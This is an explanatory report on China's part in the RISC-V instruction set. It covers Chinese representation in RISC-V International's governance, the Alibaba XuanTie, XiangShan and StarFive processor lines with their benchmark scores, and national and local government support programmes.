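# China's role in RISC-V: members, processors, state support and sanctions

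## What RISC-V is and which Chinese organisations help govern it

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an open instruction set architecture (ISA), a published list of the basic commands that a processor carries out. Krste Asanović and two graduate students, Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman, began it at the University of California, Berkeley in May 2010. Anyone may build a processor that follows the list without paying for a licence. RISC-V International, a member-run association in Switzerland, maintains the standard, and companies pay it for a say in how the standard develops. Chinese companies and state institutes make up close to half of its top-paying members. Chinese chip designers have adopted RISC-V to save on licence fees and to limit the damage that US sanctions could do to them, Che reported in *Tech war* (South China Morning Post, May 2022).

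### Instruction set, core and chip

A program reaches a processor as a series of simple commands, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program if a result is zero. The ISA defines which commands exist and how each is written in ones and zeros. RISC-V International compares the ISA to a dictionary, since it defines the commands but cannot run a program itself.

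A core is a design for a circuit that carries out an ISA's commands. Two teams can design very different cores for the same ISA, such as one that uses little enough power for a light switch and one fast enough for a server. A chip is a piece of silicon onto which a factory has printed one or more cores, along with memory controllers and other circuits.

Only the ISA is free. A company that wants a RISC-V core must design one or get a design from someone else, often for a fee, and the designer may keep the details secret. Making the chip then requires specialised design software and a factory, which the standard doesn't provide.

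The two dominant ISAs, Arm and x86, are proprietary. Arm controls its own, and Intel and AMD control x86. These companies decide who may build processors that use their instruction sets, on what terms, and which instructions to add. They can also refuse customers, or a government can require them to. In late 2022 Arm could not export its advanced Neoverse V designs to Chinese companies, according to an industry insider cited in the South China Morning Post's *Tencent joins open-source chip design community RISC-V*. Neoverse V is a family of cores, however. Companies that use RISC-V don't depend on an instruction set's owner, but a company that loses access to a good core still has to find another one.

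Nobody owns the RISC-V instruction set. According to RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V*, the Berkeley researchers effectively put the instruction encoding into the public domain when they published it, and they filed no patents on it. RISC-V International does control the RISC-V trademark, which only members may use on products, and only if those products comply with the specification.

This freedom makes compatibility harder. RISC-V has a small base and dozens of optional extensions, and designers may add commands of their own, so two legitimate RISC-V chips may not run the same software. To address this, the association defines profiles, which are fixed sets of features that every chip of a certain class must have. RVA23, ratified in October 2024, covers 64-bit processors that run full operating systems. HPCwire's *RISC-V Announces Ratification of the RVA23 Profile Standard* (2024)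 presents it as a way to move software between chips from different makers. RVA23 requires the vector extension, which applies one command to many numbers at once, and the hypervisor extension, which helps one machine host several operating systems. The fuller release in Design & Reuse's *RISC-V Announces Ratification of the RVA23 Profile Standard* (2024) links the vector commands to AI and cryptography.

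### The move to Switzerland

The RISC-V Foundation started in 2015 with 36 founding members and was incorporated in the US state of Delaware. By November 2019 it had more than 325 members, including Alibaba and Huawei, and several foreign members had raised concerns about possible US trade curbs, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Calista Redmond, then the chief executive, told Reuters that people around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" with an association incorporated outside the United States, according to Swissinfo. In March 2020 the group became RISC-V International, a Swiss association. One of the main US restrictions such members had to consider is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive items under US export rules.

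RISC-V International says that no single country, company or event prompted its move, that the United States had placed no export restrictions on RISC-V, and that the move did not circumvent any. Che, however, wrote that the association moved to avoid certain US trade regulations. The two accounts can be reconciled. The association knew of no existing rule against RISC-V, but its members were deciding whether to invest in the architecture for decades and feared that such a rule might come.

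### What a membership buys

Anyone can use RISC-V without joining RISC-V International, so the membership fee mainly buys influence over how the standard develops. The Board of Directors ratifies specifications. The Technical Steering Committee (TSC) supervises the working groups and decides which specifications reach the board. The prices below come from RISC-V International's *Benefits of Membership*, and the rights come from its *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026) and technical policies.

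| Tier | Annual fee | On the board | On the TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier, with board seat | $250,000 | Names one director | Names one delegate |
| Premier, without board seat | $100,000 | Votes with strategic members for three directors | Names one delegate |
| Strategic | $2,000 to $35,000, depending on size | Votes for the same three directors | Votes for two delegates |
| Community (universities, non-profits, some individuals) | Free | Votes for two directors | Votes for one delegate |

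Premier members that pay the lower fee therefore have the same say in technical work as those that pay the higher fee, but they have no guaranteed seat on the body that makes the final decisions.

### Chinese seats from 2022 to 2026

Che found that Chinese members made up half of the 20 premier members in May 2022. When Tencent joined, around December of that year, the South China Morning Post reported that 13 of the 25 premier members were Chinese, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the telecoms supplier ZTE and the state-sponsored Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip. In March 2025 陳 (Chen), writing for the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, reported 11 of 24.

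Those are counts of members. The association's website allows a finer count for late 2026, because it lists directors and committee delegates separately. On 24 November 2026 RISC-V International listed 22 directors, 17 of them from premier members. Six of the 17 represent Chinese organisations: Huawei, the processor maker Phytium, the chip company ESWIN, the AI chip designer Stream Computing, the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip, and RIOS Laboratory, whose co-director also teaches at the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute. (Andes, a Taiwanese company, is not in this count.)

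On 25 October RISC-V International listed 18 premier delegates to the TSC, nine of them from Chinese organisations. Huawei, ESWIN, Stream Computing, the Beijing institute and RIOS appear again, along with Alibaba, Tencent and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one for software and one for computing technology. Alibaba has a delegate but no director, although an older, undated board list from RISC-V International includes one of its vice-presidents. Neither of the 2026 lists comes with an explanation.

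| Date | Group | Chinese | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Premier members | 10 | 20 | Che |
| December 2022 | Premier members | 13 | 25 | South China Morning Post |
| March 2025 | Premier members | 11 | 24 | 陳 |
| 25 October 2026 | Premier delegates on the TSC | 9 | 18 | RISC-V International |
| 24 November 2026 | Premier directors | 6 | 17 | RISC-V International |

The figures 13 of 25 and 6 of 17 are not directly comparable, because the first counts members and the second counts directors. Combining the two lists from 2026 gives a fairer comparison. Together they name 21 premier members, including Phytium, Google and Microsoft, which have directors but are missing from the committee list. Ten of the 21 are Chinese, or 48 per cent, compared with 50 and 52 per cent in 2022 and 46 per cent in March 2025. The 2026 figure is approximate because the lists are a month apart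 and the committee list may be incomplete, but the Chinese share of premier membership seems to have barely changed in four years.

Chinese organisations hold only the board seats that come with the higher fee. Hongbin Zhang of the Academy's Institute of Software stood for one of the three strategic seats in RISC-V International's *2026 Board of Directors Elections* (2026), and Jam Zhou of the Shanghai Open Processor Innovation Center stood for a community seat. Neither is on the November board, whose five elected directors all come from European or American organisations. The directors that Chinese organisations send are not always Chinese. On the older list, the RIOS seat was held by David Patterson, the American professor who directed the Berkeley laboratory where RISC-V began.

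### How a specification passes

Work on a new part of the standard usually starts with a proposal for a task group, and at least three premier or strategic members must promise to take part. Under RISC-V International's *Policies & Procedures*, the proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast in the Technical Steering Committee (TSC) and then the board's approval. The group then writes a specification, which goes through internal and architectural reviews and four weeks of public comment. If a simple majority of the TSC approves, the specification goes to the board for ratification, the last step in the *RISC-V Development Process*. Each member has one vote, which a company shares with its affiliates.

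RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026) lists 29 voters, 12 of them from Chinese organisations. The list is longer than October's partly because it includes Phytium, ZTE's chip business Sanechips and a smaller company, Kubuds. If all 29 delegates vote, the 12 cannot approve a specification on their own, but they could block a new task group if at least ten of them voted against it. The tallies in RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* show no sign of voting blocs. No TSC vote from late March to early August 2026 drew more than two objections, and a revision of the RVA23 profile passed its freeze vote, which comes before public review, by 19 to 0.

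Influence comes earlier, in the groups that draft the text. The clearest Chinese example concerns matrix instructions. AI models spend much of their computing time multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices, and a matrix instruction lets a processor multiply whole blocks of these numbers with one command. Alibaba's XuanTie processor team began research on this in 2022, published its own design and built it into its own cores, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba DAMO Academy Senior Expert Elected Chair of RISC-V International Foundation AME* (2025). A newsletter from RISC-V International (2023) lists Alibaba engineer Chou Jing as acting chair of the association's new group for a separate matrix unit. In March 2025 the group, by then called the Attached Matrix Extension group, elected Zhao Siqi of Alibaba chair.

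Alibaba has an interest in a final standard close to what its cores already do, but the group it leads has been slow to produce one. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*, members approved a package of load, store and multiplication instructions by 17 to 1 in September 2025, but in December they had to recall a vote on data types and look for a more flexible framework. In July 2026 the TSC gave the group another year. Two other groups are working on different ways to add matrix arithmetic. Philipp Tomsich of the Austrian consultancy VRULL wrote the specification for one of these, the Integrated Matrix Extension, and the group has a co-chair from Andes. Alibaba has therefore led only one of three competing approaches and does not control how RISC-V handles AI.

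Chinese engineers also take part in other technical work. David Chen, Stream Computing's director on the board, is vice-chair of the association's AI and machine learning group and of the committee for applications and tools. RISC-V International's *2026-03-04 TSC Meeting* (2026) records that Guo Ren of Alibaba proposed a group to define instructions that hand work to shared devices in a single step, and that the chairs sent the proposal to members for review. At the same meeting, the cryptography group mentioned possible support for Chinese encryption standards.

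Many seat holders, though, do little visible work. In RISC-V International's *2025-12-10 TSC Overflow Meeting* (2025), Ken Dockser of the chip company Tenstorrent presented a new rule that, from January 2026, delegates must take part in at least half of all meetings and votes over three months or face probation. The meeting recorded in RISC-V International's *2026-04-01 TSC Meeting* (2026) drew 15 voters, one short of a quorum, and could not approve the minutes of the February and March meetings.

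Attendance by Chinese members varied widely at four TSC meetings, held in December 2025 and in March, April and May 2026. Alibaba, ESWIN and the Academy's Institute of Software had someone at all four. The voting delegates of Huawei, Tencent, Phytium, Stream Computing, RIOS and the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology attended none. Nvidia, Synopsys and the Brazilian science ministry also missed all four, so absence was not limited to Chinese members. The March and April meetings began at 10 or 11 at night in Beijing. Absent delegates can still vote online. In May RISC-V International noted that four of seven members at risk had kept their status by voting, while Sanechips, the Institute of Computing Technology and Synopsys were moving to probation. The number of eligible voters then fell from 29 to 26. Under the policies in force since July 2026, a delegate on probation cannot vote,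 and must submit a declaration of intent and attend every meeting for 30 days to regain the vote.

### A second route through ISO

The association is also seeking outside recognition for its standard. In October 2025 ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the two main international standards organisations, accepted it as a submitter of publicly available specifications. Its chief executive, Gallo (2025), explained in *RISC-V Takes First Step Toward International Standardization* that RISC-V International can now submit its documents as draft international standards.

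The instruction set manual was the first candidate for an international standard. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* (2026), lists 29 May 2026 as the registration date for the draft of the first volume, which covers the instructions available to ordinary programs. Germany's standards body took comments until 23 October on that volume (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1*, 2026) and on the volume for operating systems (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-2*, 2026). No instruction set architecture has become an international standard before, according to Gallo. Phil Wennblom, who chairs JTC 1, expects the status to help with market access, because many countries base their national standards on international ones.

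## Three Chinese processor families: XuanTie, XiangShan and StarFive

Chinese companies can get RISC-V cores in several ways. Alibaba sells licences to its XuanTie cores, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences gives away the source code of its XiangShan core. StarFive, a smaller company, started with cores from the American firm SiFive.

### XuanTie

Alibaba entered processor design by buying C-Sky Microsystems, a Hangzhou company that designed small 32-bit cores for embedded devices. It announced the acquisition in April 2018, and that September it spun a chip subsidiary, T-Head, out of its research arm, DAMO Academy. T-Head's first processor, the XuanTie 910 (now usually called the C910), followed in July 2019.

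XuanTie is now a DAMO Academy brand, according to 凤凰网's *阿里达摩院：玄铁芯片出货超60亿颗，首发车规增强芯片E908A* (2026), though many reports still credit T-Head. T-Head applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September 2026 and will remain an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). Alibaba also uses Arm, in T-Head's 128-core Yitian 710 server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-Made 128-Core Arm Chip Takes Overall Performance Lead in Integer Workloads*.

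Alibaba's shipment figures for XuanTie include chips that other companies build with licensed cores, as well as Alibaba's own. In October 2026 DAMO's chief scientist, Meng Jianyi, said that over 6 billion chips with XuanTie cores had shipped, according to 网易's *玄铁出货超60亿颗！达摩院补齐软硬生态，重塑RISC-V高端局！* (2026). These are embedded chips, such as microcontrollers and chips for wireless links, displays and audio, so the total is a poor measure of Alibaba's position in servers.

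Alibaba has also published the C910's design, as OpenC910, for other companies to modify. Its newest core, the C950, is less open. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) notes that the core is a licensed product, although Alibaba has contributed compilers and other programming tools for it to public projects.

Alibaba began to push seriously into servers in 2025, when it launched the C930. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba launches RISC-V-based XuanTie C930 server CPU* lists three designs that were to follow it, for AI acceleration, cars and high-speed connections. Alibaba unveiled the C950 on 24 March 2026. It runs at up to 3.2 GHz (3.2 billion clock cycles a second) on a 5-nanometre manufacturing process, and a single core scores over 70 on SPECint2006, an old test of how fast a processor runs ordinary programs. CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils flagship RISC-V chip XuanTie C950 to meet surging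 AI demand* (2026) puts its overall performance at more than three times that of the earlier C920.

Alibaba announced the C950 as a core for other companies to build into chips, though many headlines called it a chip. Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026) more accurately called it a "chip design". Alibaba said that it had verified the design on a 5-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026). This shows that the design can be manufactured, but not that anyone sells it. In October Meng expected the first servers with the C950 in 2027, 网易 reported. A week later 东方财富网's *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026) listed the C950 among chips that were no longer just exhibition demos. Meng's date is the better guide because he speaks for the designer.

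### Running a language model on the C950

Neural networks rely on both matrix and vector operations (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, *RISC-V and Machine Learning*, 2026). The C950 has a unit for each, and Alibaba calls the matrix unit the Tensor Processing Engine.

Sources disagree on where the matrix unit sits. *Alibaba's RISC-V CPU runs AI natively* (Peddie, 2026) places it inside the core, while CNX Software describes a coprocessor that Alibaba offers as a separate design block. In both accounts the work stays on one chip, so the computer does not need a graphics processor. The unit uses Alibaba's own version 0.5 of the matrix instructions, which RISC-V International has not yet standardised, so programs written for it may need changes later.

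On 19 August 2026 DAMO announced that a C950 had run Qwen 3.8-27B, an Alibaba language model with 27 billion parameters, without a graphics processor. *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU* (钟, 2026) reports that it produced the first token (a short piece of text) within 1.9 seconds and ran at 30 tokens a second. The article describes the C950 as a finished 64-core processor, but DAMO probably used a test system, given Meng's date for the first servers.

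The speed is impressive but somewhat hard to interpret, because 钟 gives neither the memory nor the number format. A model of this kind normally reads all of its parameters from memory for every token. At four bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes, so generating 30 tokens a second would require reading about 405 gigabytes a second. The Yitian 710's eight memory channels can deliver 307 gigabytes a second. DAMO must have used faster memory or a technique that yields several tokens for each pass through the model.

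### XiangShan

The Academy's Institute of Computing Technology began XiangShan in 2019 and started writing the processor's code in June 2020. It publishes the design under the Mulan Permissive Software License, version 2, a Chinese licence with equally valid Chinese and English texts. Companies may sell modified versions of the design without publishing their changes, and XiangShan's documentation gives this as a reason for choosing the licence.

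The team also publishes its testing tools, which matter because a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive to correct. *XiangShan* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. DiffTest runs a simulation of the processor alongside a simple reference model of the instruction set and compares the results, so engineers see an error soon after it occurs. LightSSS saves regular snapshots of the simulation, so engineers can return to the last one before a failure and replay the simulation from there in detail. Taking a snapshot every ten seconds slows the simulation by less than 0.1 per cent.

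XiangShan is an out-of-order core, as is the C950. A simpler core carries out instructions in the order in which the program lists them, and if one instruction needs a number from memory, all the later ones wait. The XiangShan team's simulations assume that memory takes 70 nanoseconds to respond, which is 210 clock cycles at 3 GHz. An out-of-order core does other work in the meantime. In the 2024 version of Kunminghu, XiangShan's third generation, this works as follows:

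1. The core predicts which way the program will branch and fetches instructions from there. A wrong prediction costs 16 cycles.
2. It decodes up to six instructions per cycle and gives each result its own storage slot, so that instructions that reuse the same register name do not overwrite each other's results.
3. The instructions wait in queues. Once an instruction's inputs are ready, a free arithmetic unit can carry it out, even if earlier instructions are still waiting.
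4. The core makes the results final in the program's original order and discards any that followed a wrong prediction.

Suppose a program loads a price from memory, adds tax to it, and then increases an unrelated counter by one. The core can't add the tax until the price arrives, but it can update the counter immediately. The more instructions a core can keep in progress, the more of this independent work it can find. Kunminghu's list of work in progress has 160 entries of up to six operations each, or 960 operations at most. According to TrendForce, the C950 decodes eight instructions per cycle and keeps more than 1,000 in progress.

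XiangShan's first generation, Yanqihu, was sent for manufacturing in July 2021 and ran at 1.3 GHz on a 28-nanometre process. Wang and colleagues compare the second, Nanhu, with Arm's Cortex-A76 and intend it for industrial control, where low power use and small size matter. They compare the third, Kunminghu, with Arm's Neoverse N2, a server core.

The Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip, a non-profit whose founding members include companies, handles much of the work needed to turn XiangShan from a research design into a product that companies can sell. In 2024 the XiangShan project had two parallel development teams and planned a test chip of each architecture every year. Its partners' projects included a 5-nanometre AI chip and server processors. The institute also tests the Anolis operating system on XiangShan, from installation to typical server workloads, according to OpenAnolis-小助手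 (2026), in *报名倒计时3天！2026 RISC-V Summit 中国峰会龙蜥生态分论坛亮点抢先看*.

*聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局* (冀, 2026) reports that China Mobile, China Telecom, ZTE, Tencent and Alibaba are helping to develop the next Kunminghu, which is a free alternative to the cores that Alibaba sells.

### A server chip that draws on both families

The Hangzhou company SpacemiT uses Kunminghu commercially in the V100, a server processor it released with the XiangShan team in October 2026. The V100 has 46 cores, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026). Six are Kunminghu cores that run at up to 2.1 GHz, and 40 are SpacemiT's own X100 cores, which run at up to 2.4 GHz. The chip is rated at 120 watts and uses a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than the C950's. A server can hold two V100s.

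SpacemiT's chief executive, Chen Zhijian, told Securities Daily that the company had developed the chip's key designs itself, according to 冀. That is only partly right, because the Kunminghu cores come from XiangShan, and SpacemiT based the X100 on Alibaba's OpenC910, according to heise online's *RISC-V CPU for servers with 12-nanometer technology from China*. The V100 is good evidence that publishing a core helps other companies, since a fairly small firm built a server processor from two published designs in about three years.

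SpacemiT first planned the chip with up to 64 X100 cores and no Kunminghu cores. Tom's Hardware's *China's SpacemiT develops 64-core RISC-V datacenter CPU* compared that version's single-core speed to that of outdated Intel Xeon and AMD Opteron processors. SpacemiT's *RISC-V Breakthrough* (2025) gives the X100 a little over 9 SPECint2006 points per GHz, or about 22 points at 2.4 GHz. If the six Kunminghu cores reach the 16.5 points per GHz that the Academy announced for XiangShan in March 2026, each would score about 35 at 2.1 GHz. They would suit tasks that cannot be split among many cores.

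冀 calls the V100 the first chip to meet the whole RISC-V server specification. A data centre can install a standard operating system on a chip that meets the specification, without needing a special version for that chip. SpacemiT has announced three types of server that use the V100, but neither 冀 nor ServerNews gives sales figures.

### StarFive

StarFive began in Shanghai in 2018 as the Chinese partner of SiFive, the company that RISC-V's three Berkeley inventors founded to sell cores. StarFive's best-known chip, the JH7110, has four SiFive U74 cores, which carry out instructions in order at up to 1.5 GHz. StarFive sells it on the VisionFive 2, a cheap single-board computer that many programmers have used to adapt Linux software to RISC-V. The chip is far slower than a server processor, but developers could buy it years before the C950 or the V100 existed.

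The JH7110's instruction set was free, so StarFive owed Arm nothing for it, but the company still depended on an American company for the core. StarFive has since designed its own out-of-order cores, called Dubhe. Its server work includes a management controller, the small chip that monitors a server and can restart it remotely. Its chairman, Xu Tao, has long predicted that RISC-V could share the processor market with x86 and Arm, according to 虎嗅's *英伟达CPU压境，中国RISC-V迎战* (2026).

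### How the scores compare

SPECint2006 scores a processor by how fast it runs a set of programs compared with a reference machine, so a higher score means a faster processor. Designers often divide the score by the clock rate to show how much a core does in each cycle. The C950 scores 70 at 3.2 GHz, or about 22 points per GHz. At 16.5 points per GHz, a XiangShan core would score 49.5 at 3 GHz.

| Core | Points per GHz | Version and conditions | Source |
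|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C950 | about 22 | 3.2 GHz, 5 nm | CNX Software |
| XuanTie C930 | 17 | Meng's figure, October 2026 | 网易 |
| Kunminghu | 16.7 | Simulation at 3 GHz, improved compiler, 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| XiangShan | 16.5 | Version and conditions not stated, March 2026 | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Leading Chinese open-source core, not named | 14.78 | Eight-core network, June 2026 | 虎嗅 |
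| Kunminghu | 14.7 | Same simulation, standard compiler, 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| Nanhu V2 | about 10 | Finished chip at 2.5 GHz | Wang and colleagues |
| SpacemiT X100 | over 9 | 2.5 GHz, 12 nm | SpacemiT |

Such figures are hard to compare because they depend on the compiler as well as the processor. A compiler translates a program into the processor's instructions, and a better one produces a shorter or faster sequence. Wang and colleagues raised Kunminghu's simulated score from 44.00 to 49.96, or almost 14 per cent, with compiler improvements alone.

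This also affects how to read the 16.5 points that the Academy announced in March 2026. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026) calls the figure "measured" but names neither the version nor the compiler. The score is no higher than the team's best simulated result from 2024, so the announcement may mean that real hardware has matched the simulation. That would be a solid achievement, but the announcement is weak evidence of a faster design. The unnamed core that scored 14.78 is probably also a Kunminghu, and the compiler could explain most of the gap between the two figures.

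The XiangShan team simulates selected parts of each program with an assumed memory speed, so a finished chip may do better or worse. A core's score per GHz also tends to fall as its clock rate rises, because memory doesn't speed up with the core and each wait for memory takes more cycles at 3 GHz than at 2 GHz. The C930's figure was reported as 15 at its launch, and Meng gave it as 17 in 2026.

According to 虎嗅, Chinese designers treat 15 points per GHz as the threshold for high-performance computing because x86 and Arm designs of that class start at roughly that level. At least five Chinese companies that sell cores have passed it. But the score measures one core on an old test from SPEC, which has since released two newer suites and has already published a result for an Intel Xeon on the latest, CPU2026 (SPEC, 2026).

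The 2017 suite allows a rough comparison with current server processors. Sharwood (2026) reported in *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China’s top AI models* that photos from the C950's launch suggest a result of "2.6GHz", presumably meaning 2.6 points per GHz, or about 8.3 points at 3.2 GHz. SPEC (2025) lists 14.3 for Intel's Xeon 6960P, a 72-core server processor that runs at up to 3.9 GHz. Intel's test lets a program use several cores where it can, which exaggerates the Xeon's single-core lead, but probably not by enough to account for the whole difference. Huawei's Kunpeng 920, an older Arm server chip, is well behind the C950, with an estimated 3.32 points at 2.6 GHz on a single-copy test by jia.je.

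Sharwood judged the C950 to be years behind Western processors. He cited an analysis by Laurie Kirk, a researcher at Google, that put it nearly level with Apple's M1 chip from 2020. His judgment seems fair for general-purpose speed, and the gap may widen before the first C950 servers arrive in 2027.

In tests reported by 虎嗅, Chinese RISC-V processors encoded and decoded video at about 90 per cent of the speed of x86 processors of the same generation, and encrypted data 1.88 times as fast.

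## Government support, from industry alliances to national plans

XiangShan came out of a state research institute, and Shanghai's city government has promoted RISC-V since 2018, before the ministries in Beijing took it up. As of March 2025, the central government had not mentioned RISC-V in policy, according to Che and Goh in *Exclusive-China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say*. Officials have since promised support in several speeches, but most of the funding amounts on record come from cities and provinces.

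### Three bodies with similar names

Shanghai initiated the China RISC-V Industry Alliance (CRVIC) in 2018, according to a speech by the city's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, in GMT8 Press' *Shanghai will further enhance cooperation with the RISC-V International Foundation* (2025). Wayne Dai, founder of the chip design company VeriSilicon, has chaired the trade association, which had 198 members at the end of 2024. CRVIC draws up industry standards and encourages companies to work together, according to a study by the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology, which compared other cities' RISC-V programmes in order to plan Chongqing's own.

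The China RISC-V Alliance is a separate organisation with closer ties to academic research. It promotes open-source chip designs, including XiangShan. Its leader is Yungang Bao, and Science and Technology Daily's *我国芯片攻关再突破* (2026) confirms that he is also deputy director of the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology.

The China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA) has a RISC-V committee, whose executive secretary-general is Zhou Meng. This committee works most closely with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the main ministry for chip policy. In November 2025 it co-hosted a conference in Zhuhai, where an MIIT vice-minister gave the opening address. Two state institutes and their partners also released a RISC-V "standards system" there, a plan of the standards the industry needs, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.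 Chinese standards cannot change the instruction set itself, but they can affect how companies in China test and use RISC-V chips.

Other places have since set up their own alliances. Chongqing's began in November 2025 with 30 members, and Xu Tao of StarFive became the first president of one in Hong Kong. Shanghai also has a new research body, the Shanghai Open Source Computing Research Institute. In *China accelerates RISC-V localization with new Shanghai research hub*, Li describes it as the country's second key platform after the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip, and lists distributed AI systems among its priorities.

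### The guidance that Reuters reported

On 4 March 2025 Che and Goh reported for Reuters that China planned to issue its first nationwide guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips. (Some later accounts place this in 2024.) Two unnamed sources told them that eight government bodies were drafting the document and might release it that month. The eight included MIIT, the science ministry, the internet regulator and the intellectual property office, none of which responded to Reuters. VeriSilicon's shares rose by the 10 per cent daily limit after the report.

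There is no clear sign that the eight bodies ever published the guidance. The Chongqing commission writes that MIIT and other departments issued documents in support of RISC-V in 2025, but it doesn't name the documents. In November 2025 the vice-minister in Zhuhai still promised to step up "top-level planning", which suggests, though only weakly, that no plan from the eight bodies had come out that spring. The ministries may also have put parts of the draft into other policies.

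### Procurement rules

China's rules on government computers are older than the reported guidance and do not promote RISC-V. On 26 December 2023, the finance ministry and MIIT issued guidelines that require government departments to buy computers with "safe and reliable" processors. Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the guidelines would shut out Intel and AMD because the state testing agency's list of approved processors included only those from Chinese suppliers.

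That first list had 18 processors, including chips from Huawei and Phytium. Chinese processor makers use a mix of x86, Arm and homegrown architectures, according to the Financial Times passage in OODA Loop's *China blocks use of Intel and AMD chips in government computers*. The passage does not mention RISC-V, and two other sources suggest that the list did not include it. A 2023 draft government standard for buying operating systems requires them to support "ARM, LoongArch, MIPS, SW64, x86" and similar platforms, without naming RISC-V. In June 2026, 虎嗅 reported that all six of China's established processor makers had passed the state evaluation, and that at least one of them was only then trying RISC-V for its next generation.

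The rules have therefore helped RISC-V's Chinese competitors so far. One competitor, Loongson, designed its own instruction set, LoongArch, and says its processors need no foreign licence. In June 2025 its 3C6000 server processor held Level II certification, then the highest grade available, according to China Central Television's *新一代国产通用处理器发布* (2025). Loongson can already offer government buyers independence from Arm and x86, which is one of the main attractions of RISC-V.

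The list also matters more than it did in 2023. State-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure increasingly use it as a reference when they buy equipment, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*. In May 2026 the evaluators added nine AI chips, two of them from Alibaba's T-Head, with certificates valid for three years. These are accelerators for training and running AI models, so we can infer little from their approval about RISC-V's chances as a main processor. Makers of RISC-V server chips will probably need to pass the same evaluation before they can sell widely to the state.

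### What the ministry has said since

MIIT has publicly supported RISC-V more strongly over time, and through more senior officials. In July 2025 Shi Huikang, deputy director of its electronic information department, spoke at the RISC-V summit in Shanghai. An attendee's account in Design And Reuse's *China Unyielding Ascent in RISC-V* (2025) quotes him as calling RISC-V a "pivotal technology" for China. SESEC reported that vice-minister Xiong Jijun, speaking in Zhuhai four months later, called RISC-V a key route to self-reliance in AI chips and high-performance processors.

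Xiong went further on 10 April 2026, at a national conference on electronics manufacturing in Wuhan. He set out priorities for the period of the 15th five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The list in China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* starts with faster industrial deployment of RISC-V, ahead of AI devices and an effort to curb ruinous competition in solar panels. (China Policy writes "fifth-generation RISC-V", but this isn't a new version. Chinese officials call RISC-V the "fifth-generation reduced instruction set", because the V stands for five.)

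This is good evidence that the ministry takes RISC-V seriously, but weaker evidence about the five-year plan, since a vice-minister can set priorities for his industry that the plan doesn't name.

A programme for data centres could matter more than any of these speeches. 虎嗅 reported in June 2026 that MIIT had issued a special programme that year for "high-quality development" related to RISC-V in data centres. Such programmes often fund projects that companies apply to carry out. However, 虎嗅 mentions it in only one sentence, without a title or budget, so it is unclear how much money is involved or whether any company has received funding.

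### Ruyi, a state-funded operating system

The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented Ruyi, an operating system for RISC-V, together with XiangShan at a forum in Beijing on 26 March 2026. Developers wrote most of today's operating systems for x86 or Arm and later adapted them to RISC-V. The Academy's Institute of Software designed Ruyi specifically for RISC-V, optimised it for chips like XiangShan and supplies programming tools with it. Wu Yanjun, the institute's deputy director, told Science and Technology Daily that Ruyi should connect chip makers with software developers and the groups that maintain other operating systems.

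Ruyi was the first operating system to support the RVA23 profile, according to Xinhua's *China unveils major RISC-V achievements, opens new path for open-source chip industry* (2026). Science and Technology Daily instead describes it as the first operating system in China to support RISC-V natively. Neither report includes the number of computers running Ruyi or the amount the Academy spent on it.

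Ruyi addresses a weakness in RISC-V's software, which chip companies have little reason to pay for because their competitors can use it too. The Chongqing commission gives the example of openEuler, a Linux-based operating system started by Huawei, which has more than 30,000 software packages for x86 and Arm but only about 3,000 for RISC-V. A new operating system cannot close that gap by itself, because someone still has to adapt and test each program. For commercial software, that is usually the company that owns it.

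### Local programmes

City and provincial governments have been more specific than the ministries. The table lists the main programmes that the Chongqing commission describes, with existing programmes separated from planned ones.

| Place | Measure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chongqing | RISC-V action plan, 2025 | Not stated | Issued |
| Chongqing | Fund for RISC-V and LED displays | 10 billion yuan, 3 billion of it at first | Proposed |
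| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area | RISC-V action plan | Not stated | Issued |
| Chengdu High-tech Zone | RISC-V industry fund | 1 billion yuan | Reported as set up |
| Zhejiang | Funding for a RISC-V research centre | 1 billion yuan | Reported as granted |
| Hefei | Chip factory, with the company GigaDevice | 5 billion yuan | Due to open in 2025 |

Chongqing's action plan aims to build a complete local industry, from core design to manufacturing and testing. The city wants to start with chips for cars, because its factories can build about 3 million vehicles a year. A second plan, from November 2025, makes RISC-V eligible for the city's industrial funds as a technology for AI devices.

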